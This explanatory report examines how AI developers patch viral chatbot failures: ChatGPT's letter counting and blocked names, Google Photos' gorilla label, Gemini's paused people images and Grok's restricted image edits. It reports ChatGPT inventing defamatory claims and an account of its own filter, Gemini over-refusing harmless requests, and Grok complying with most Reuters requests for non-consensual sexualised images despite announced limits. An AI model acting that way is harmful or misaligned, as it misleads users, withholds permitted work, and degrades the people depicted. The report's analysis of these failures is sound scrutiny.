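# Narrow fixes to viral chatbot failures: blocked words, patched riddles and withdrawn features

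## What a narrow fix is and where it can be made

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude sometimes get very easy questions wrong. When a screenshot of such a mistake spreads online, the company may make a narrow fix, which corrects the chatbot's answer to that question but leaves it failing on similar ones.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that "at long last" the chatbot could count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", and one posted a reply in which ChatGPT counted a single r. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* says the one-r answer came up repeatedly. Both outlets raised the suspicion that OpenAI had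 hard-coded the answer for "strawberry", meaning that someone had written it in for that word alone. Neither had evidence for this beyond the wrong answers for "cranberry".

The viral prompt is the exact input whose bad answer spread online, here the question about "strawberry". A variant is a different input that poses the same kind of problem, such as the question about "cranberry". A reversed variant is the viral prompt with a small edit that makes its original right answer wrong, such as changing the word to "strawbery", which has two r's. Reversed variants are useful because a chatbot that answered "three" for every berry would be right about both "strawberry" and "cranberry" without counting anything.

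A narrow fix corrects the viral prompt but few or none of its variants. A general fix also corrects the variants and causes no new errors on reversed variants. A quiet fix is one the developer makes without announcing it or saying what changed.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

ChatGPT and Claude are each built from a language model with other software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training and which turn a text into a likely continuation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) described ChatGPT as a stack of AI models and content filters. A developer can try to fix a bad answer at several points in such a stack, though not every product has all of them. These points differ greatly in how fast they can be changed and how much else changes with them.

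A rule may determine whether a feature answers at all, before any model writes a response. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, depend on such a rule, which Google calls triggering. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the summaries are meant to appear where they add something to the ordinary results and where the company has high confidence in their quality. Google tries not to show them for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, or for searches where the web has little good material. The rule can cover a whole subject or just a phrase. When it blocks a summary, the user gets the usual list of links.

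What a narrow fix covers can change within hours. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 Google removed the summaries from certain searches about liver tests, after a report that they gave normal ranges without regard to age, sex or ethnicity. The removal covered only specific phrases, not health searches in general. The Guardian, which had investigated the summaries, found that rewordings such as "lft reference range" could still produce one. The news site Storyboard18 reported that several hours after the Guardian published, none of the rewordings tested produced a summary, though Google still offered to put the same questions to AI Mode, its more conversational search feature. Google could remove the summaries from these searches without improving its answers about liver tests.

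A trigger rule is hard to test from outside because wording affects it even when nobody has fixed anything. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches in March and April 2026 and found that a summary appeared for 13.7% of them (WashU, 2026). The rate was nearly 65% for searches phrased as questions and only 9.5% for the rest. Among searches that were not questions, it rose from 9.9% for a single word to 38.7% for six words or more. The team compared different searches, not rewordings of the same one, so these figures do not show how often rewording a search changes whether a summary appears. Still, a tester who shortens a question to two keywords and sees no summary should hesitate to attribute that to a fix.

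If the feature does answer, the model receives the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation and that the company revises it periodically. A system prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can edit it in an evening. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had concluded by the Sunday that the model was misbehaving and released a new system prompt late that night. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these prompts on his blog, quoted an OpenAI employee calling the edit an "antidote".

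An edit to the system prompt affects every conversation that uses that prompt, but only within the app. Anthropic's revisions do not apply to the Claude API, through which other companies' programs use the model. Within the app, the reach of an edit depends on its wording. Breunig (2025), another blogger, compared the prompts of two generations of Claude and picked out what he called hot-fixes, short instructions against known embarrassments. In the older prompt, which was written for Claude 3.7 and ran to 16,739 words, one hot-fix told Claude to number the letters one by one whenever a user asked it to count them. Another, aimed at reversed variants, told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the user had altered the puzzle. Both apply to a whole class of questions rather than to a particular word or riddle. A third covered a single fact, that Donald Trump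 was president, which the model could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024.

A broadly worded instruction is a general fix only if the model applies it to inputs that nobody at the company tried. Testing on variants is the only way to establish that.

Users rarely see the system prompt, but they may notice its effects, such as a sudden habit of numbering letters. Anthropic is unusual in publishing its prompts. It publishes only one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions for other chats private. Published prompts are a useful record of repairs. Willison has suggested reading a system prompt as a list of what a model used to do before someone told it not to. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) traces several additions and deletions over about ten weeks. Anthropic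 added a line allowing Claude to decline a one-word answer on a contested subject, which makes a popular trick for producing damaging screenshots less effective. It dropped a line against the words "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the newer model no longer overused them. It also removed the line about the president once the model's own knowledge extended to January 2026.

Many chatbots also fetch web pages, files, or the output of a program before they answer. A developer can change what they fetch without changing the model. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza, which came from a discussion forum, and produced a summary on eating rocks that drew on a satirical article. Google reported in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, that it had limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, among more than a dozen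 changes it made within a couple of weeks. A change like this affects every search that would have drawn on the same sort of page. Users can also see its effect, because the links under the summary change. However, a summary can still be wrong when its sources are good. The researchers at WashU checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the pages cited for them and found that about 11% were either unsupported or contradicted by those pages.

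Tools work in a similar way. A chatbot with a short program for counting letters will get the count right for any word, provided it uses the program. Search can supply information about recent events in general, while the line about the president covered only one. Claude 3.7 was instructed to offer a search when a question might benefit from one. Breunig noted that in Claude 4 the instruction changed to searching immediately on time-sensitive topics.

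Changing the model's weights takes longest. A developer trains the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Between launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. Such updates can affect everything the model is used for, and their effects are hard to confine. OpenAI's early assessment of the update that produced the flattery was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause it.

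Further training can still be narrow. A developer can add the viral prompt and its correct answer to the training examples, and the user would see only a correct reply. Breunig found that the counting instruction was gone from Claude 4's prompt and that Claude 4 still got "strawberry" right, so he judged that training had "almost certainly" replaced the instruction. That is a reasonable guess, but the training may have been narrow. The question he reported trying was the most famous of its kind, and a model trained on that one word would also have answered it correctly.

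An output filter is software outside the model that checks the text or images the model has produced and stops or replaces them. In 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever certain people's names came up. The user saw the error message "I'm unable to produce a response", and the chat ended. Ars Technica traced this to a hard-coded filter, probably added in response to complaints that the model had made false statements about real people. The same names caused no errors through the API. Such a filter can be changed quickly. OpenAI lifted the block on one name, "David Mayer", about a week after Reddit users began asking about it. But the filter does not stop false statements about people who aren't on its list, and it also blocks harmless uses of the listed names. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, could not get help sorting a class list.

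The last resort is to withdraw the feature or restore an older version. On the Monday after its overnight edit, OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to the previous GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. This removed the flattering update along with its improvements, including work on memory and fresher data. Withdrawing a feature outright goes further, because it stops every output, good and bad, and users lose something they could do the day before. It reliably ends a public failure but doesn't show how the feature will behave if it comes back.

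### Narrow, quiet and incomplete

A fix can be narrow, it can be made quietly, and it can leave the wider failure in place. These are separate criticisms, and a change can deserve one without the others. Whether a fix is narrow depends on which inputs it corrects, whether it is quiet depends on what the developer told people, and whether it left the wider failure in place depends on what still goes wrong afterwards.

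Anthropic's line about the president was a narrow fix that the company published, but the model still lacked information about everything else that had happened after its training data ended. Google's liver-test removals were narrow at first, and the company made them quietly. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company does not comment on individual removals. If Breunig guessed correctly about Claude 4, its training may have been a general fix that outsiders could discover only by comparing two prompts and trying a question. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o was broad and public, but the company admitted that it had not proactively announced the update it was undoing.

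The "strawberry" case is hard to place among these. OpenAI advertised the result, but neither outlet that tested it reported what the company had changed. ChatGPT still sometimes failed to count letters correctly. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, described a viral video from that September in which it miscounted the e's in a word.

A narrow fix can be complete. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for one museum because one web page lists them incorrectly, correcting that page solves the whole problem. A narrow fix is not enough when the mistake is one of a group of related mistakes, and people cannot tell from the viral prompt alone whether it is.

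The corrected answer also doesn't show how it was produced. A line in the system prompt, a program that counts letters, new training or a typed-in reply would all return three r's for "strawberry", and a model that nobody had changed might also get it right by chance. The disappearance of a public failure therefore doesn't by itself show whether the behaviour behind it has changed.

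## Outputs blocked by word: "gorilla" in Google Photos and "David Mayer" in ChatGPT

If a developer fixes a problem by blocking a word, people who need that word for an ordinary purpose eventually notice that it is missing. Google blocked the word "gorilla" in its photo app in 2015, and in late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write any of six names.

### The "gorilla" label in Google Photos

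Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It used a model trained on labelled pictures, rather than a chatbot, to attach words such as "lake" to users' photos so that users could search for them. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) recounts how, a couple of months after the release, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". The word has a long history as a racist insult. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

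Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect of social, said the company was also "working on longer-term fixes". Business2Community quotes him as saying that these concerned both the words to be careful about in photos of people and the image recognition itself, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes three tests of the app carried out more than two years later. In the first, the magazine searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. Searches for pandas and poodles worked well, but "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned "no results". The app did find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans. It also found capuchin and colobus monkeys, but only when the search left out the word "monkey". This result shows most clearly that Google had blocked a word, because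 the app could still recognise the animals.

Wired then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two nonprofit organisations. Some came up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". In the third test, Wired used more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research to see how the app handled people. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos, sorted correctly by gender but not by race. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the 2015 incident, and now also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

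The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects, and compared Google's app with those of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but missed the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys. The only primates it found were lemurs. The block seems to have grown since Wired's test, in which searches had found baboons and orangutans. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because it had decided that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The missing baboons were therefore probably not ordinary recognition errors, although the two tests used different pictures.

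Apple's app behaved in much the same way, returning results for "gorilla" only where the word itself appeared in a photo, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

Google has probably been able to recognise gorillas for some time. When the New York Times gave a photo of one to Google Lens, the company's tool for searching the web with a picture, Lens showed similar photos of other gorillas but did not name the animal. For a photo of a dog, it suggested the likely breed. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but did not want to risk another mistake.

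Two former Google employees told the New York Times that the original fault came from having too few Black people in the training pictures. Google says that it has since diversified its image collections, which would be a general fix if it worked. But if Photos never labels anything a gorilla, nobody outside the company can find out whether its model would still confuse a Black person with one.

The block corrected variants, since it kept the word off photos of every Black user, not only Alciné's. But the app failed on photos of real gorillas, which work like a reversed variant because "gorilla" is the right label there. The block also could not fix the same fault in other Google products. A former employee said that, years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company had to correct this before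 customers could use the product. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists a 2020 case in which Google's image labelling returned "gun" for a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". It had been gone for eight years when the New York Times ran its test. The result may not describe the app today, because in May 2024 Google announced an experimental new way of searching it, built on Gemini, its family of AI models (Selier, 2024, *Ask Photos*).

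### The names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

On 26 November 2024 a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". The question spread over the following weekend, partly because some users connected the name with David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir of the banking family and a frequent subject of conspiracy theories. On 2 December, 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that ChatGPT also would not produce the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Users working together on social media found three more such names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

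If a user typed any of the six names anywhere in a message, even in the middle of a long conversation about something else, ChatGPT returned its "unable to produce a response" error and ended the chat.

This behaviour fits the hard-coded output filter that Ars Technica blamed much better than it fits a refusal by the model. When a model declines a request, it writes its refusal in ordinary sentences, usually worded differently each time, and the user can object or change the subject. Here the same error appeared for every listed name, whatever the user had asked, and it ended the conversation.

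404 Media reported that ChatGPT broke off even when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that checked only users' messages would have let this one through, because it doesn't contain "David Mayer". This suggests that the software was checking ChatGPT's reply and stopped it once the name appeared.

Further evidence is that the error did not occur in the API or in OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out its models. If a model had been trained to avoid "Brian Hood", it should have avoided the name there too, provided that the app and the API were running the same model. The cause was therefore most likely something that OpenAI had added to the app.

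OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names, but a spokesperson told the Guardian that one of the company's tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer" and "prevented it from appearing in responses, which it shouldn't have". The company was working on a fix. The spokesperson did not say how the tool came to flag that name, or whether the other five were also mistakes.

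By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other five names still produced the error. The newspaper also asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write the name, and got an answer about "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". This answer is not evidence of the real cause, because a model has no information about the software around it unless the developer describes that software in the prompt or the training data, and it can write a plausible explanation without it.

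As far as published reports show, The Independent's check was also the last to test each name individually, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT still blocks Hood, Turley, Zittrain, Faber and Scorza. OpenAI has not said whether it does.

### Why OpenAI listed these people

The reason is well documented only for Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to act. The dispute ended in April 2023, when the company agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica noticed while writing about his case that ChatGPT broke off at his name. That was well over a year before "David Mayer" made such blocks famous, and Ars Technica thinks the block on Hood's name may have been the first.

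Turley had a similar grievance. In April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing someone on a trip that never took place, and had falsely claimed that he was teaching at a faculty where he had never taught. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. This is a plausible reason for OpenAI to have blocked his name, but nobody has confirmed it. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued the company, that it had never contacted him and that he did not know why the error occurred.

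Zittrain had no known dispute with OpenAI. He had recently written in The Atlantic about the need to control AI agents, and some people looked for a link to the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both professors. 404 Media entered the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT answered normally. Ars Technica also got no error when it tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Suing OpenAI therefore did not guarantee that a person's name would be blocked, and Turley's name was blocked even though he had not sued.

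Scorza was a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* records him as present when the authority adopted a decision against OpenAI, three and a half weeks before the Reddit post. The decision carried a fine of €15 million, which the Court of Rome annulled in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The timing suggests a connection but proves little, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company added his name to the list.

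Many users guessed that the listed people had asked OpenAI to erase their data, as European law allows. This is quite plausible for Scorza, a privacy regulator, but neither Ars Technica nor the Independent reports a request from him. Neither explains the block on David Faber or identifies which David Faber it concerned. Ars Technica found no evidence for the Rothschild theory about David Mayer, and OpenAI's statement that the block on that name was a mistake is the only explanation on record.

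### What matching a name does

A filter of this kind only matches characters, so it can't distinguish between people who share a name or between true and false sentences. Hood complained about one false claim, that he had been to prison, but the filter blocked every ChatGPT sentence containing his name, including any that explained he was the whistleblower.

The block also affected everyone who shared a listed name. Ars Technica estimated that there are hundreds if not thousands of David Mayers. If one of them had asked ChatGPT to improve a cover letter, the conversation would have ended when the reply reached the signature, and the error message didn't indicate that the name was the cause. A third party could also trigger the block on purpose by putting a listed name in material that someone else asked ChatGPT to read.

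A filter that matches names protects only the people on its list, and it can miss them too. If ChatGPT had repeated the bribery story about "the mayor" without naming him, a filter for "Brian Hood" would not have caught it.

The filter also does not change what the model has learned, so the false associations that led to the story about Hood could remain in the weights. Developers could still get text containing his name through the API, which fits this. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether that text repeated the old accusation, and a newer model might have stopped producing it for other reasons.

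### Blocking and the rights to accuracy and erasure

In Europe, the law also bears on whether it is enough to hide a false statement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. People can demand that a company correct or delete false data about them, and they can ask for a copy of the data it holds on them. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI under these rules.

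noyb filed the first complaint, in Austria, in April 2024, seven months before anyone on Reddit asked about David Mayer. The complainant was a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. noyb did not name him, but its founder Max Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI refused his request for a correction, saying it had no way to correct the date. The company could block data on prompts that contained his name, but this would have blocked everything else about him too. OpenAI also argued that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

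This account comes from noyb, but it closely matches what users later saw. By OpenAI's own description, its filter could block a wrong birthday only by blocking all information about the person. The company treated this as a reason not to act in Schrems's case, but it seems to have accepted this side effect for Hood and four or five others.

The second complaint, noyb's *Complaint* (2025), concerns a much more serious error. noyb filed it with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen's question was a variant of the one about Hood with a different name, so ChatGPT's filter would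 not have helped him.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order the company to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until its answers about him were accurate. It also asked the authority to temporarily limit the processing of his data and suggested a fine. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP. In its terms, which noyb quotes, OpenAI warns users that the service's output may not accurately reflect real people.

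By the time noyb filed, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had given it web search, and it now looked people up when a user asked who they were. This is a broader fix than blocking a name, because it can improve answers about people nobody at OpenAI has heard of, and it doesn't block answers about others with the same name. However, it works only when ChatGPT searches. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that it is also legally insufficient, because the false data may remain in the model and the GDPR applies equally to data a company holds internally and data it displays.

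Much depends on whether the model contains anything to correct. If training has left a stable link between Hood's name and a bribery conviction, a filter hides that link without removing it, and noyb's argument is strong. The invented murders attributed to Holmen may be different. A model that has hardly seen a name can make up a story on the spot, and may make up another one the next time. The false statement would then exist only in the reply and the saved conversation, and there may be no particular record to erase. Deleting Holmen's data would not cure the model's tendency to invent, which affects everyone. Lawyers also disagree about whether the output itself is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the answer depends on whether an invented statement appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen, with its real town and real family,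 appeared factual.

Erasing someone from the training data is difficult for a more practical reason. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a different complaint, from a person in the Netherlands who wanted to see the data that OpenAI had used about them. The company explained that its training data has no index by person. It searched for an exact identifier, such as an email address, and found no matches, but such a search would miss other mentions of the same person. It offered to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs, which could affect later models but not the one already in use. The regulator closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last letter, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI's response was sufficient.

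Neither noyb complaint has produced a decision. Both have moved to the Irish regulator, which has been responsible for cross-border complaints against OpenAI since the company set up its European business in Dublin. noyb had tried to prevent this in Holmen's case by directing the complaint at the American company, arguing that the Dublin office had no real say over the model. noyb's case pages listed the Austrian complaint as pending about 19 months after filing and Holmen's after 20.

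Canadian regulators have got further, under different laws. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities published a joint investigation, which found that OpenAI had not given everyone an accessible and effective way to correct or delete their information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists what the company has changed since. OpenAI now uses web search to handle correction requests. It has also developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure while ChatGPT continues to provide other public information about them, which it had told Schrems it could not do.

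OpenAI may have replaced some of the old name blocks with this method, but the regulators do not mention those names. They also do not describe how the method works, so it could be a more precise output filter or something closer to the model. Their testing cannot show how reliable it is because, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), they tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, between November 2023 and May 2024, and OpenAI applied its new measures only to later models. To test it, an outsider would have to ask a current version of ChatGPT for a blocked birthday in several ways, and then ask for the birthday of someone else with the same name.

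## Image features withdrawn or restricted: Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2026

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers. The requests that led to such pictures were ordinary and contained no word that Google could sensibly block, so the company stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. In January 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had a far more harmful problem, because people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of real women and children. xAI kept the image feature running and restricted it in steps.

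### Google's pause on pictures of people

Gemini, formerly Bard, made pictures of people using Imagen 2, a Google model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The feature was only three weeks old when users of X began sharing its mistakes on Wednesday 21 February. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, an NPR story, mentions pictures of the Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to produce white people when users asked for them. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Another user claimed that asking for more historical accuracy had made the pictures less accurate.

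The next morning Google announced on X that it was pausing the generation of images of people and would release an improved version soon. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which gave two causes.

The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was wrong. Some of these requests specified a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and others concerned a particular culture or period. Large image collections contain mostly white people, and some show most doctors as men, so without such tuning a model trained on them tends to repeat these patterns. Google also has users all over the world, and Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see more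 than one ethnicity.

The second cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

These faults need different repairs. Gemini needs to recognise which requests call for variety so that it stops drawing Black Founding Fathers. It also needs to get better at telling harmless requests from sensitive ones so that it stops refusing the harmless ones. Raghavan did not say whether Google had tuned the feature by training a model further or by adding instructions to users' requests, so outsiders could not judge how much work the repairs would take.

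Google publicly announced the pause the day it began and explained it the next day. By the following Tuesday, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". The pause was broad, covering pictures of dog walkers and footballers as well as popes and soldiers. Because Gemini would not make pictures of people at all, no variant of the viral prompts could produce a wrong picture of a person.

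But the pause didn't fix the feature, and Gemini would have made the same mistakes if Google had switched it back on unchanged. As it had with gorillas in Google Photos, Google prevented the errors by giving up the correct results too, though this time it promised to bring the feature back.

The pause also did not apply to Gemini's written answers, some of which had spread online. Musk had shared a screenshot in which a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and Gemini replied that it was difficult to say. When NPR asked Gemini the same question a few days later, it answered that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths. Michigan Public says the answer "appears to have been fixed", but one question can't show whether Google corrected that answer alone, improved a whole class of comparisons or changed nothing.

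### The return of people with Imagen 3

Pichai told staff that Google would fix and relaunch the service within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Imagen 3, a newer image model, was coming to Gemini for everyone. At first, only paying customers on Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise would be able to generate pictures of people. They received an early-access version of the feature, starting in English, and Google said it would gradually add more users and languages.

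Gemini still would not make photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or scenes with excessive gore, violence or sex.

Google was much vaguer about what it had fixed. It listed "technical improvements", better sets of test prompts, clear product principles, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It did not describe the technical improvements or mention either of the causes Raghavan had given in February. Google had also replaced the image model, so outsiders could not have told whether any improvement in the pictures in August came from new tuning or from the new model.

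Google also published no test results with the relaunch. They would have been useful, because correcting one of Gemini's errors can easily bring back another. If Google had simply removed the tuning, the Founding Fathers would be white again, but a request for "a doctor" might go back to producing mostly men. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, seems to have been aware of this. In a statement quoted by Morris, he said Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests and would tune Gemini further for historical ones.

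To find out whether Google managed both, a tester would need at least two sets of prompts, scored separately. One set would contain open-ended requests, such as "a doctor", and the tester would make many pictures from each and count who appeared in them. The other would contain requests where the period or the user's own words determine who should appear. Pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words but call for different pictures would be particularly informative. For example, a range of skin colours is right for a German soldier today but misleading for one in 1943. The tester would also have to count refusals, because a model that declined every historical request would make no historical mistakes.

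Such a test would show how a current model behaves but not how much it has improved since February 2024. To measure the improvement, someone would have had to run the same prompts on the original feature before Google switched it off. The viral screenshots are no substitute, because people shared the most striking failures and had no reason to share the pictures that came out right.

### How xAI restricted Grok

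People could use Grok through its account on X, Musk's social network, where it replied to users in public, or through a separate app and the website Grok.com. X and xAI both belong to Musk's company SpaceX.

Complaints began after Grok gained a button for editing any picture on X just before Christmas 2025, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Some people used it to undress others in photographs without their consent. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", of whom 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The group used Google's Gemini to judge ages, so the last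 figure is rough. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok generated, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

X first responded on Saturday 3 January with a statement, but did not restrict Grok. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the company blamed the people who had requested illegal images and warned them that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences.

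The first restriction came on Friday 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. X had previously offered this for free within daily limits. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the separate app still generated images for free.

On Wednesday 14 January X announced limits on the images themselves. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that "technological measures" now stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The limit applied to everyone, including subscribers. X did not say what the measures were. TechSpot says X still required a subscription for all other image requests to the Grok account, and mentions early reports that people could easily get round the new limit.

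According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X's ban on edits applied in every country, but Grok would refuse to generate new images of real people in revealing clothing only where such images were illegal. X did not list those countries.

After these two rounds of restrictions, what Grok would do for a user depended on whether they paid, where they lived, whether they were editing a photograph or asking for a new picture, and whether they used Grok's public X account or the separate app. The public account, where everyone could see the results, was the most tightly restricted.

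### What testers found afterwards

Within days, Guardian reporters tried Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, outside X. According to LBC, it still undressed women in photographs the reporters uploaded and turned some of the photographs into short sexualised videos they had not requested.

Reuters ran a larger test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and said the people pictured had not consented. In the first batch, between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second batch, on 27 and 28 January,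 Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%.

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that xAI had changed anything in between. Even if Grok had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one in ten such comparisons. Reuters does not say whether it used the same prompts in both batches. It asked X and xAI what they had changed, but neither answered the question, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

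Reuters began its test after X announced the January limits, so it has no earlier success rate for comparison. It found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. The restrictions therefore seem to have worked on public posts, but the chatbot still made such images for individual users. The drop in public images does not show that Grok had lost the ability to make them or that xAI had trained it to refuse.

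The 24 unsuccessful attempts are hard to interpret. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In the others, it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. An error message may come from an output filter, as with ChatGPT's blocked names, or from an ordinary technical fault. Counting every missing image as a successful safeguard would therefore overstate how often Grok detected an inappropriate request.

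The test also did not measure how Grok handled requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts, because the reporters made no such requests. Nor do the results show whether X had set up its country restrictions properly. A reporter in London obtained sexualised images of a colleague, but Britain's law against creating or requesting intimate images without consent took effect only on 6 February. X may not have counted Britain among the places where such images were illegal at the time of the test.

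Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok.com in June. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The images may be older than the restrictions, so they do not prove that Grok was still producing such material in June, but xAI had not cleared them from its own website five months after announcing the limits.

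### What regulators could reach

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. xAI introduced the subscription requirement on 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

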